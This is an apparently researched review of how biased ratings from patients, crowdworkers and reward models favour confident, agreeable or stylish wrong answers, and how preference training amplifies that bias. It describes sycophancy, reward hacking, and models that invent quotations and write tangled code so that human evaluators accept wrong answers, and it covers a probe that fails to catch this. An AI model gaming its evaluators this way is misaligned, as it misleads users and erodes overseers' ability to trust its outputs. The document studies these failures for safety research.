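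In Sharp and colleagues' data, the estimated effect of antibiotics on ratings was, if anything, larger when patients saw their own doctor than when they saw another, but it was not significant in either group. The data therefore don't support the idea that antibiotics matter most when doctor and patient are strangers, as they often are online. Kaiser averaged ten questions, while the online study counted five-star reviews, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

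Healio's *Antibiotic prescribing influences patient satisfaction* (2015) reports a similar tendency in English general practices. Ashworth and colleagues compared antibiotic prescribing with survey results at about 7,800 practices. More frequent prescribing predicted higher scores on every measure of satisfaction with doctors and practices, although the link was weakest for patients' overall experience.

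Research on other kinds of unneeded care suggests the opposite. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) looked at eight medical services that offered no clinical benefit to the patients who received them, including brain scans for uncomplicated headaches and prostate cancer tests for men of 75 or older.

Sanghavi and colleagues measured unneeded care in one sample of a doctor's patients and took satisfaction ratings from another sample that barely overlapped with it. They separated the samples because people who place great value on medicine may see doctors often, receive many unnecessary tests and also rate doctors highly. Unneeded care would then be correlated with satisfaction across patients even if it had no effect on satisfaction. The study covered 100,743 doctors and other primary care professionals, who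 had an average of about 258 patients each.

Professionals whose patients received more unneeded care did not get better patient ratings. The only notable difference was in waiting times, where professionals whose patients received the most unneeded care scored 0.448 points lower on a 10-point scale than those whose patients received the least. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that disorganised or overwhelmed practices may substitute tests for more demanding work. They argue that their findings challenge the claim that patient ratings encourage unnecessary care and the injuries that follow. However, patients may have chosen their doctors in ways the data don't capture, and the study covered only people on traditional Medicare.

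These results don't necessarily conflict with the research on antibiotics, which weren't among the eight services. A patient with a bad cough may hope for an antibiotic and know at once whether the doctor has prescribed one, but have no opinion about an unnecessary hormone test. If so, ratings rise when doctors meet an expectation, not simply when they provide more care.

Doctors can also refuse what a patient expects without losing the patient's goodwill. Fenton and colleagues cite studies in which patients stayed satisfied after a refusal if the doctor had addressed their concerns, though these conversations take longer. RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014) similarly reports that patients care more about good communication than about getting a specific treatment. A chatbot's kind and thorough explanation of why ibuprofen is dangerous might likewise satisfy the man on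 warfarin as much as permission to take it.

### When ratings affect pay

There is much less evidence about what happens when money depends on the scores. The 2016 hospital study, *The risk-outcome-experience triad*, notes that national patient-survey scores had improved only modestly over three years, while Medicare was offering payments for higher scores. Scores might have improved without the payments, so the trend doesn't show what the payments achieved or whether medical care got better or worse.

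One suggestive finding, cited by Fenton and colleagues, is that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced imaging for recent low back pain. Sanghavi and colleagues studied eight services, including back scans for uncomplicated pain, and found that patients didn't reward professionals for providing more of these services. Doctors may therefore order unneeded scans because they mistakenly expect the scans to please patients. A reward model can be wrong in a similar way, since it too only estimates what raters prefer.

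*The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*, a 2003 survey of 1,050 US physicians, warned that doctors might hesitate to refuse inappropriate requests because patient satisfaction could affect their income. Online medicine can add competition for patients. On the service Martinez studied, patients could see doctors' ratings and often distinguished between a doctor with 4.7 stars and one rated slightly higher, according to the public radio station KETR (2018).

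Martinez's team proposed leaving visits for respiratory infections out of doctors' overall ratings, which would remove patient approval from the incentive where it is most misleading. Cohen (2018), in *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles*, also interviewed the researcher Mangione-Smith, who wanted incentives to bring prescribing rates closer to the actual share of bacterial infections. This would replace approval with a measure of whether treatment was appropriate.

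Fenton and colleagues suggested relaxing satisfaction incentives so that doctors would feel freer to tell patients unwelcome truths about substance abuse, failure to follow treatment, and the risks of tests the patients had asked for. They did not want to abandon patient ratings.

### Satisfied patients often do better

Most published comparisons associate satisfaction with better care or better health. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, a medical review, summarises a 2013 survey by Doyle and colleagues, which covered 55 studies of patient experience, safety and effectiveness. The *Primer* gives the results as 77% positive, 22% showing no association and less than 1% negative. These percentages presumably refer to individual results rather than whole studies, since 1% of 55 studies is less than one study.

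The *Primer* also cites research by Boulding and colleagues in which satisfied patients had fewer hospital readmissions, and another study in which surgical patients had better results at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores. FierceHealthcare's *Link between patient satisfaction and better outcomes is stronger than experts thought* describes an analysis by Trzeciak and colleagues of more than 3,000 US hospitals. Hospitals with better patient-experience scores tended to have better clinical outcomes, including fewer readmissions.

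These findings don't prove that satisfaction improves health, because a well-run hospital may have both courteous nurses and careful surgeons. Researchers can't randomly assign patients to be satisfied or dissatisfied, as the *Primer* points out, so almost all the evidence on this question is observational.

The link between patient experience and survival also varies across groups. *Healthcare Experiences Are Associated with Colorectal Cancer Mortality*, a study of 5,135 older patients, found it only in particular racial groups. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status* cites a lung cancer study in which better experiences with specialists were associated with lower mortality among White, Hispanic and Asian patients.

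Good communication could also plausibly improve health. According to the *Primer*, satisfied patients are more likely to follow their treatment plans and to intend to keep follow-up appointments. A doctor who wins a patient's cooperation may therefore do more good than an equally knowledgeable one who doesn't, provided the treatment is right, but that cooperation makes a wrong treatment more dangerous.

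### What patients can judge

Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, compared patients' opinions of their care with its technical quality. They studied 236 vulnerable people aged 65 or older in two US health plans. To measure technical quality, they used medical records and interviews to check whether care for 22 conditions met a list of standards, such as whether a patient had received the appropriate treatment. They also asked patients how well their doctors communicated and how they rated their care overall.

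Patients who reported better communication gave higher overall ratings, but technical quality had no statistically significant association with those ratings. A sample of 236 could easily miss a weak relationship, and frail older people may judge care differently from other patients. Still, in these data a high rating did not indicate whether someone had received good treatment. RAND (2006), which took part in the research, quotes lead author John Chang as saying that anyone who wants to know the technical quality of care should consult medical records.

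Patients also tend to rate doctors on an overall impression, according to Fiscella, Franks and colleagues (2007), who note high correlations between scales meant to measure different things. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers showed the same tendency when they checked irrelevant answers for factual errors.

*When High Scores Hide Realities* (Brierley, 2026) compared satisfaction scores with patients' written comments and found contradictions between them, showing that a high score can hide a patient's complaints.

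Patients' ratings are still useful. Patients are usually the best source of information about whether a doctor explained something clearly or kept them waiting. They also notice some bad outcomes. *Organization and Quality of Emergency Thoracic Surgical Care in Multidisciplinary Hospitals* reports a small survey of chest-surgery patients in Kazakhstan, in which those with treatment complications were much less satisfied (odds ratio 0.11 for being in a higher satisfaction category).

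Patients can take a complication into account only if it appears before they fill out the survey. The man on warfarin might rate the chatbot's advice within seconds, before he has taken the ibuprofen. Someone comparing answers for a training dataset will normally never learn what happened to the person who asked.

### Lay ratings of AI medical answers

One study of this problem in AI, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), asked lay people to rate medical answers whose accuracy doctors had already assessed. The researchers collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged the results, and their ratings put 56% of the AI answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. *NEJM AI* later published the research as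 *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025).

In the main experiment, 96 people each saw ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written the answers. They judged whether each answer was valid and rated it on several scales from 1 to 5.

| Lay judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
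| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers as valid, and they rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. If all the low-accuracy answers were wrong, 87% would be the false positive rate, and approval from these raters would be very weak evidence that an answer was right.

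There are two reasons not to take the 87% at face value: participants rated the high-accuracy answers better on all four measures, and each group contained only 30 answers. For validity, trustworthiness and completeness, the p-values for this difference ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, so the study didn't clearly establish that people could tell the groups apart. But the sample was too small to show that they couldn't, and as with the preventable deaths, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real difference.

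The low-accuracy group also included answers that weren't false. The physicians could mark an answer as accurate, inaccurate or "maybe", which meant the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. Four marks of "maybe" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, even if no physician marked it inaccurate. The physicians also knew they were marking AI answers. When other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without labels showing the source, Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two.

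It isn't obvious why lay people liked the AI answers so much. The AI answers were slightly shorter on average than the doctors', but the three groups of answers didn't differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard measure of readability. Participants still rated their understanding of the AI answers higher, at about 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.0 for the doctors'. The doctors' replies printed in the paper are often abrupt, with abbreviations and typing errors, while GPT-3's are tidy.

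In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, a condition in which air is trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that a collapsed lung usually causes it, and described how to drain the air. GPT-3 replied in one sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Its answer sounds cautious and reasonable, but it leaves open an option that the doctor had ruled out.

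Another experiment labeled answers with a supposed source. Average trust in high-accuracy AI answers was 4.55 when they were labeled as coming from a doctor and 4.10 when they were labeled as coming from an AI. The labels made no significant difference to trust in low-accuracy answers. This may be because people noticed something wrong with those answers, but the study didn't test that explanation.

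GPT-3 is now very old, and its answers averaged only about 40 words, so these percentages aren't a reliable guide to how people judge current chatbots. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients and had nothing at stake. But it is still hard to judge medical advice without medical knowledge, which is one reason for developers to have physicians write the criteria for scoring AI answers.

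The medical parallel supports the view that clients judge communication well and technical correctness poorly, especially when they rate a service before any consequences appear. The antibiotic studies also suggest that clients sometimes reward a treatment that won't help them. The research does not establish that satisfying patients raises their risk of death, so Fenton's mortality figure is not good evidence that preference training makes a model dangerous. A pleasant manner may even help when the advice is sound. Studies of patients can't show what a model learns from ratings like these, because that depends on how training uses them.

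## How a small bias in ratings grows during training

Preference training can turn a mild preference among raters into a large change in what a model writes. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for the direction and size of this change. The formula applies to any trait of an answer, such as being wrong, long or confident, but they collected data only on sycophancy.

### Reweighting the starting policy

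For each prompt, one policy strikes the best balance between a high expected reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

trained probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of training, and Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting policy's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

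Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of a model's answers to the warfarin question are confidently wrong. The reward model scores these answers 1.0 and all the others 0.5, and the training strength is 2.

- Weight of a confidently wrong answer: e^(2 × 1.0) ≈ 7.39
- Weight of any other answer: e^(2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.72
- Z: 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 2.72 ≈ 3.65
- Wrong share after training: 0.2 × 7.39 / 3.65 ≈ 0.40

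The share of confidently wrong answers doubles from 20% to about 40%, even though a reward gap of 0.5 reflects only a mild preference. Under the formula for fitting reward models, this gap means raters choose the confidently wrong answer over another about 62% of the time. At a training strength of 4, the same gap would raise the share of confidently wrong answers to about 65%.

If we swap the rewards, so that wrong answers get 0.5 and the rest get 1.0, Z becomes 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 7.39 ≈ 6.46. Training then lowers the share of wrong answers from 20% to 0.2 × 2.72 / 6.46, or about 8%.

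Shapira and colleagues' theorem generalises this calculation:

change in how common a trait is = covariance(trait, e^(β × reward)) / Z

A trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight e^(β × reward) among the starting policy's answers. The same is true if the reward comes from a checklist.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the trait − average weight without it) / Z

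where p is the share of answers that have the trait before training. In the illustration this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 3.65 ≈ 0.20, which matches the rise of about 20 percentage points.

A biased reward has almost no effect when the model almost never gives the wrong answer, because the factor p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. If one answer in a thousand were wrong at the start, the same rewards and training strength would raise the share of wrong answers to just under three in a thousand. Reaching 40% would take a training strength of about 13. Biased ratings therefore do much less harm to a model that reliably warns against ibuprofen, whatever the user suggests, than to one that warns only some of the time.

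### Weak training, strong training and picking the best answer

When training is weak, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so the share of answers with the trait changes by roughly β times the covariance between the trait and the reward. The trait then becomes more common if answers with it get a higher reward on average than answers without it.

Under stronger training, average reward no longer reliably predicts which answers become more common, because the exponential magnifies the highest rewards. Suppose every answer that agrees with a mistaken user gets a reward of 1, while of every 100 corrections, 99 get 0 and one gets 3. Weak training makes agreement more common, since its average reward is higher. Above a training strength of about 2.25, the rare high-reward corrections are weighted so heavily that agreement becomes less common than it was before training. Similarly, a few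 flattering answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even when its average reward is lower.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the trait is then

N × covariance(trait, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. U depends only on how the answers rank, so a tiny gap in reward can matter as much as a large one if it is consistent. In the illustration, wrong answers always outscore the others, so the procedure returns a wrong answer whenever the sample contains one. That happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% of the time with sixteen.

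Real reward models are rarely so consistent, but picking from more answers can still lead to worse choices. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. On one set of programming problems, many of the reward models over-optimised, eventually choosing worse code as the number of answers grew.

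### What kind of rater bias matters

Optimisation amplifies a gap in rewards but doesn't create it. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the raters in cases where developers derive the reward from human comparisons. For sycophancy, the relevant comparisons are between an answer that endorses the user's false belief and one that corrects it.

For each such pair of agreeing and correcting answers, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of share / (1 − share), where share is the fraction of raters who choose the agreeing answer. A share of 50% gives 0, 62% gives about 0.5 and 38% gives about −0.5. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the average of these log-odds equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. In that case, weak training on that prompt makes the model more sycophantic if the average is above zero.

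Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without receiving a higher average reward than corrections. Suppose raters choose most agreeing answers over corrections 60% of the time, but one agreeing answer in ten is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins about 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

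Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception and so think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause makes the bias strongest when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. They didn't test this, and the Chatbot Arena and PRISM ratings described earlier give it mixed support.

### How often reward models favour agreement

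To measure the gap in practice, the researchers took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong suggestion or "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were accurate. Three public reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

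On most prompts, the reward favoured correction, so training should have reduced sycophancy there and increased it on the rest. The researchers checked both predictions by sampling answers from a different model and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples, sycophantic answers became more common where the reward favoured agreement and less common elsewhere. They also found that one model was more sycophantic after full preference training than before.

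The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone or length. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. But the gap also predicted which way answers would shift in another model that had not received those instructions, so it is less likely to be only an artefact of them. The reward models were small, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Not every prompt was a good test either. In one, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, which leaves no mistake to correct.

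### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. For the wrong answers in the warfarin illustration, the formula gives ½ × ln(7.39 / 2.72) = 0.5, which equals the gap, so the share of wrong answers stays at 20%. The researchers prove that this correction yields the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one. It therefore changes the other effects of the ratings as little as possible.

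The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that endorsed false beliefs a fifth of the time before training would still do so afterwards. To apply it, a developer needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. An automatic detector will make mistakes, and the model may learn to exploit them, for example by supporting the user's view through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, though they cite an earlier study in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

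### When style favours the wrong answer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of how reward models handle length and layout. It illustrates the problem with Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about the thought experiment and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". When the wrong sentence also had a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its reward rose to 4.66.

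The benchmark covers general chat, mathematics, programming and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three of them (Easy), the styles match in three (Normal), and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in three (Hard).

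Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The highest-scoring model overall picked the correct answer in 89.0% of Easy comparisons but only 46.6% of Hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Its Hard scores were 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. Another model scored higher on Hard than on Easy, 69.4% against 57.5%, which suggests a bias towards plain, short answers.

Some preference for the longer versions may be reasonable, since the short ones are summaries and may leave out useful detail, but that doesn't justify choosing a wrong solution over a correct one. Liu and colleagues also tested language models trained with some of these reward models. Those whose reward models scored higher on RM-Bench tended to do better in mathematics, programming and safety, but the correlation of 0.55 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

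### Where reward models stand now

Ordinary training on public data still produces this bias. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a standard preference dataset, then tried to remove its bias by changing how much each training pair counted.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall in 2024, from Liu and colleagues | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
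| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, training pairs reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so these scores don't represent the best reward models of 2026. Wang and colleagues write that a newer series, trained on 26 million carefully selected comparisons, is the most robust to length and formatting on RM-Bench, but they don't give its scores.

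Researchers have traced the bias toward longer answers to the training data. In public preference datasets, the longer answer is chosen in 56–63% of pairs, and reward models turn this modest imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. The bias can therefore grow twice, first when a developer fits the reward model and again when the developer trains a language model to earn a higher reward.

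To counter it, the researchers estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change the reward model's errors on RM-Bench. They chose weights that should reduce errors on Hard comparisons but increase them on Easy ones, and retrained the model. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, so they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14 percentage points and accuracy on Easy ones fell by 14, so the overall score barely changed. We would expect this if the original model had been relying on style, which helps on Easy comparisons and hurts on Hard ones. In chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. In mathematics it reached only 35.2%, and in programming it stayed close to 29%, so removing a preference for length did little to help the reward model recognise faulty code.

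The reweighting also damaged judgements about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these questions is to answer, and the incorrect one is to refuse. Easy accuracy on them fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Length was a useful clue in these pairs, because answering the question took more words than refusing. Restoring the pairs' normal weight recovered about two thirds of the loss.

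The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement, so the gain may be smaller on other tests. Accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0% on RewardBench 2, a separate test that they also consulted when choosing their settings.

Developers can also add training pairs in which both answers are equally good. A short and a long warning about ibuprofen, labelled as a tie, would teach a reward model that length alone doesn't make an answer better. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) found that some ties correct a bias much more than others. Selecting the most useful ones reduced reliance on misleading features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

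### Confidence is harder to separate from quality

RM-Bench varies length and formatting but not confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of confidence on five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to plain answers to factual and reasoning questions. All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

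The preference for unhedged answers matters more for persuasive error than the bias towards length, because it lets a model gain reward by sounding sure of a wrong answer. Some preference for unhedged answers is sensible when they are right, but it remained when the answers were wrong and hedging would have been more honest.

Fein and colleagues also added users' suggestions to questions that each reward model could otherwise answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. Several newer models had overcorrected for length, and were less likely to pick the correct answer to school mathematics problems when it was wordy.

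The researchers reduced the reward model's biases on hedging and length without retraining it, and with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. For hedging, they averaged the model's internal activity over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the activity along that direction before the model calculated a reward. This method didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users' wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with their correct ones or caused other problems.

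Successfully correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a reward model and a penalty for long answers. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The length penalty may discourage hedging because hedging takes extra words.

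Without the length penalty, preference training with the biased reward model left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels. So in this experiment the length penalty, which was intended as a correction, caused the overconfidence. The experiment used only one small model and one reward model, though it included four training runs at each penalty level.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testers cannot tell from any score calculated on a fixed set of answers whether a correction has removed a bias or merely shifted it, even if they know the true quality of every answer. This result fits with the covariance theorem, in which the effect of a reward depends on the answers the starting policy tends to give. The same reward model can therefore help one policy and harm another, while its RM-Bench score stays the same.

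To detect a shift, they recommend using the corrected reward model to train a policy or pick the best of several answers, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough of these measurements to show that a correction had worked.

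## The experiment on misleading human evaluators and its failed replication

A biased reward can make a model give more confident wrong answers, but people might still recognize them as wrong. Testing this requires showing people a model's wrong answers from before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this in the experiment for which they defined the rewards R*, R-human and R-train. Their evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after training than before.

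ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, published the experiment in 2025, and other researchers often cite it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses it as a real-world example of a flawed reward leading a model to persuasive sophistry. In 2026 a second team reported that the experiment's code had omitted most of the reading material from the model's input and all of it from the reward model's. When they restored the material and changed several other things, training made the model more accurate.

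### Two tasks with known answers

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens. They reduced each question's four options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. For the programming task, they used APPS, a set of Python coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, about 34 on average.

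The experiment used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters. Both models first learned to imitate example answers and then went through reinforcement learning. In one reading run, the reward came from a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY texts. In another, it came from a general reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

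For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they gave a program the full reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule was crude, but so were the evaluators' own checks, which averaged 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators. True correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

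Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per question and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts. An answer counted as accepted if the evaluator was more than 50% confident in it.

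Evaluators had three minutes for the reading task, but a 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they could only skim it or look for the relevant parts.

### What changed after training

| Run | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
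| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the run with the general reward. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The false positive rates cover only the questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each run, so each rate is uncertain by roughly ten points in either direction. Even so, chance would not easily produce rises of 18 to 24 points. The rises also don't depend on a few gullible evaluators, since the error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific run, 76% in the general run and 90% in the programming run, where p was only just below 0.05. Evaluators didn't get lazier either, as they used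 their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's.

Restricting the comparison to questions that both versions got wrong works particularly well for reading. Each question has only two options, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong one, and any difference in acceptance comes from the argument. The restriction works less well for programming, because one incorrect program can be much closer to correct than another. In one published example, the starting model's program passed none of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed about a quarter. An evaluator who accepts the trained model's program is still mistaken, but that program is better than the starting model's. In other examples, the trained model's program was worse. One passed 27% of the tests, compared with 58% for the starting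 model's, but passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, but afterwards it tended to fit the claim. One evaluator cited statistics the model had made up as the reason for agreeing with a wrong answer. The trained model also picked out real sentences that seemed to support the wrong option. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, but the trained model usually stuck to its choice.

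The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators had more trouble finding bugs by reading it, so they relied on a few simple tests, which the code often passed. The model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The researchers measured the complexity of the code, but they inferred the habits in the reading task from selected examples and evaluators' comments. Some of these habits, such as arguing consistently, would improve an answer if its conclusion were right.

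To check whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with a reward for true correctness alone. Evaluators judged answers to 160 of the original questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. In the reading task, evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". This supports the view that the original rewards taught the model to persuade. But the new reward didn't depend on the argument, so the control doesn't show what would happen with a reward for both a correct answer and a convincing argument.

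The researchers call the effect *unintended* sophistry because they never asked or trained the models to deceive anyone. They also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but the probe did no better than chance on the models in this experiment. A method that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss persuasive errors that a model learns from its reward.

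### What the model and the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment but came to doubt it, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then noticed that their trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

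A model that answers B to almost every question is making little use of the text. This happened because the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that they didn't for 86–88% of the questions. GPT-4o is a reasonable judge of this, since it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when it had the whole text.

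Given these figures, a model that answered every remaining question correctly and guessed the rest would have scored about 57%. Small hints in the wording of the options might raise this a little. The model therefore had almost no way to become more accurate, so its failure to do so in the reading task is weak evidence about preference training.

The reward model received even less information, only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, without the passage. The task-specific reward model hadn't seen the passages during its training on human verdicts either. Without the text, it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded. Similarly, a grader who didn't know that the man takes warfarin would see nothing wrong with the friendly answer about ibuprofen.

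The covariance formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that a reward with no information about which option is right should leave correctness roughly unchanged, but should make tidy arguments with quotations more common if they score higher.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. Readers could hardly have worked out from the table what each model received.

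The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A model may write dense code simply to fit that limit, so the loss of readability may not be evidence that it learned to mislead evaluators. Chandna and colleagues checked the lengths but didn't repeat the training. They suspect the cuts contributed to the result but would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of it.

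### The rerun with the full text

For the reading task with the general reward, Chandna and colleagues gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process passages that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They had the model reason before choosing an option instead of choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards, and they wrote new instructions for the reward model. To see how much the full text mattered, they also ran an ablation that kept the newer model and prompts but restored the original limits on the text.

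| Model and prompts | Text available | Accuracy | Did accuracy fall as reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | Start of passage for the policy, none for the reward model | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, revised | Same limits | Little better than guessing | No |
| Llama 3.1, revised | Full passage for both | 49% → 72% | No |

The last row is the failed replication, in which training against a reward model made the policy much more accurate. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the required format, since accuracy during training started at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing on questions with two options. But learning the format could hardly raise accuracy above 50%, so the policy must also have learned to use the text.

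In the last two rows, which use the same model and prompts, accuracy reached 72% with the full passages and stayed close to chance without them.

The middle row is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in the original experiment entirely to the missing text, but it didn't return when they removed the text again. Something else they changed must have been enough to prevent it. The newer model might be less prone to reward hacking, or the revised prompts might discourage it. The researchers didn't separate these possibilities. They say that either would show how fragile the original result is, and that a tight computing budget limited what they could run.

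One change to the prompts was to describe an automatic check that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the passage word for word, and to tell the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. Invented evidence was one of the main things that had fooled the human evaluators. If this check stayed on in the ablation, the reward model could still detect invented quotations without seeing the passage, and that alone might explain why the policy stopped gaining reward from them.

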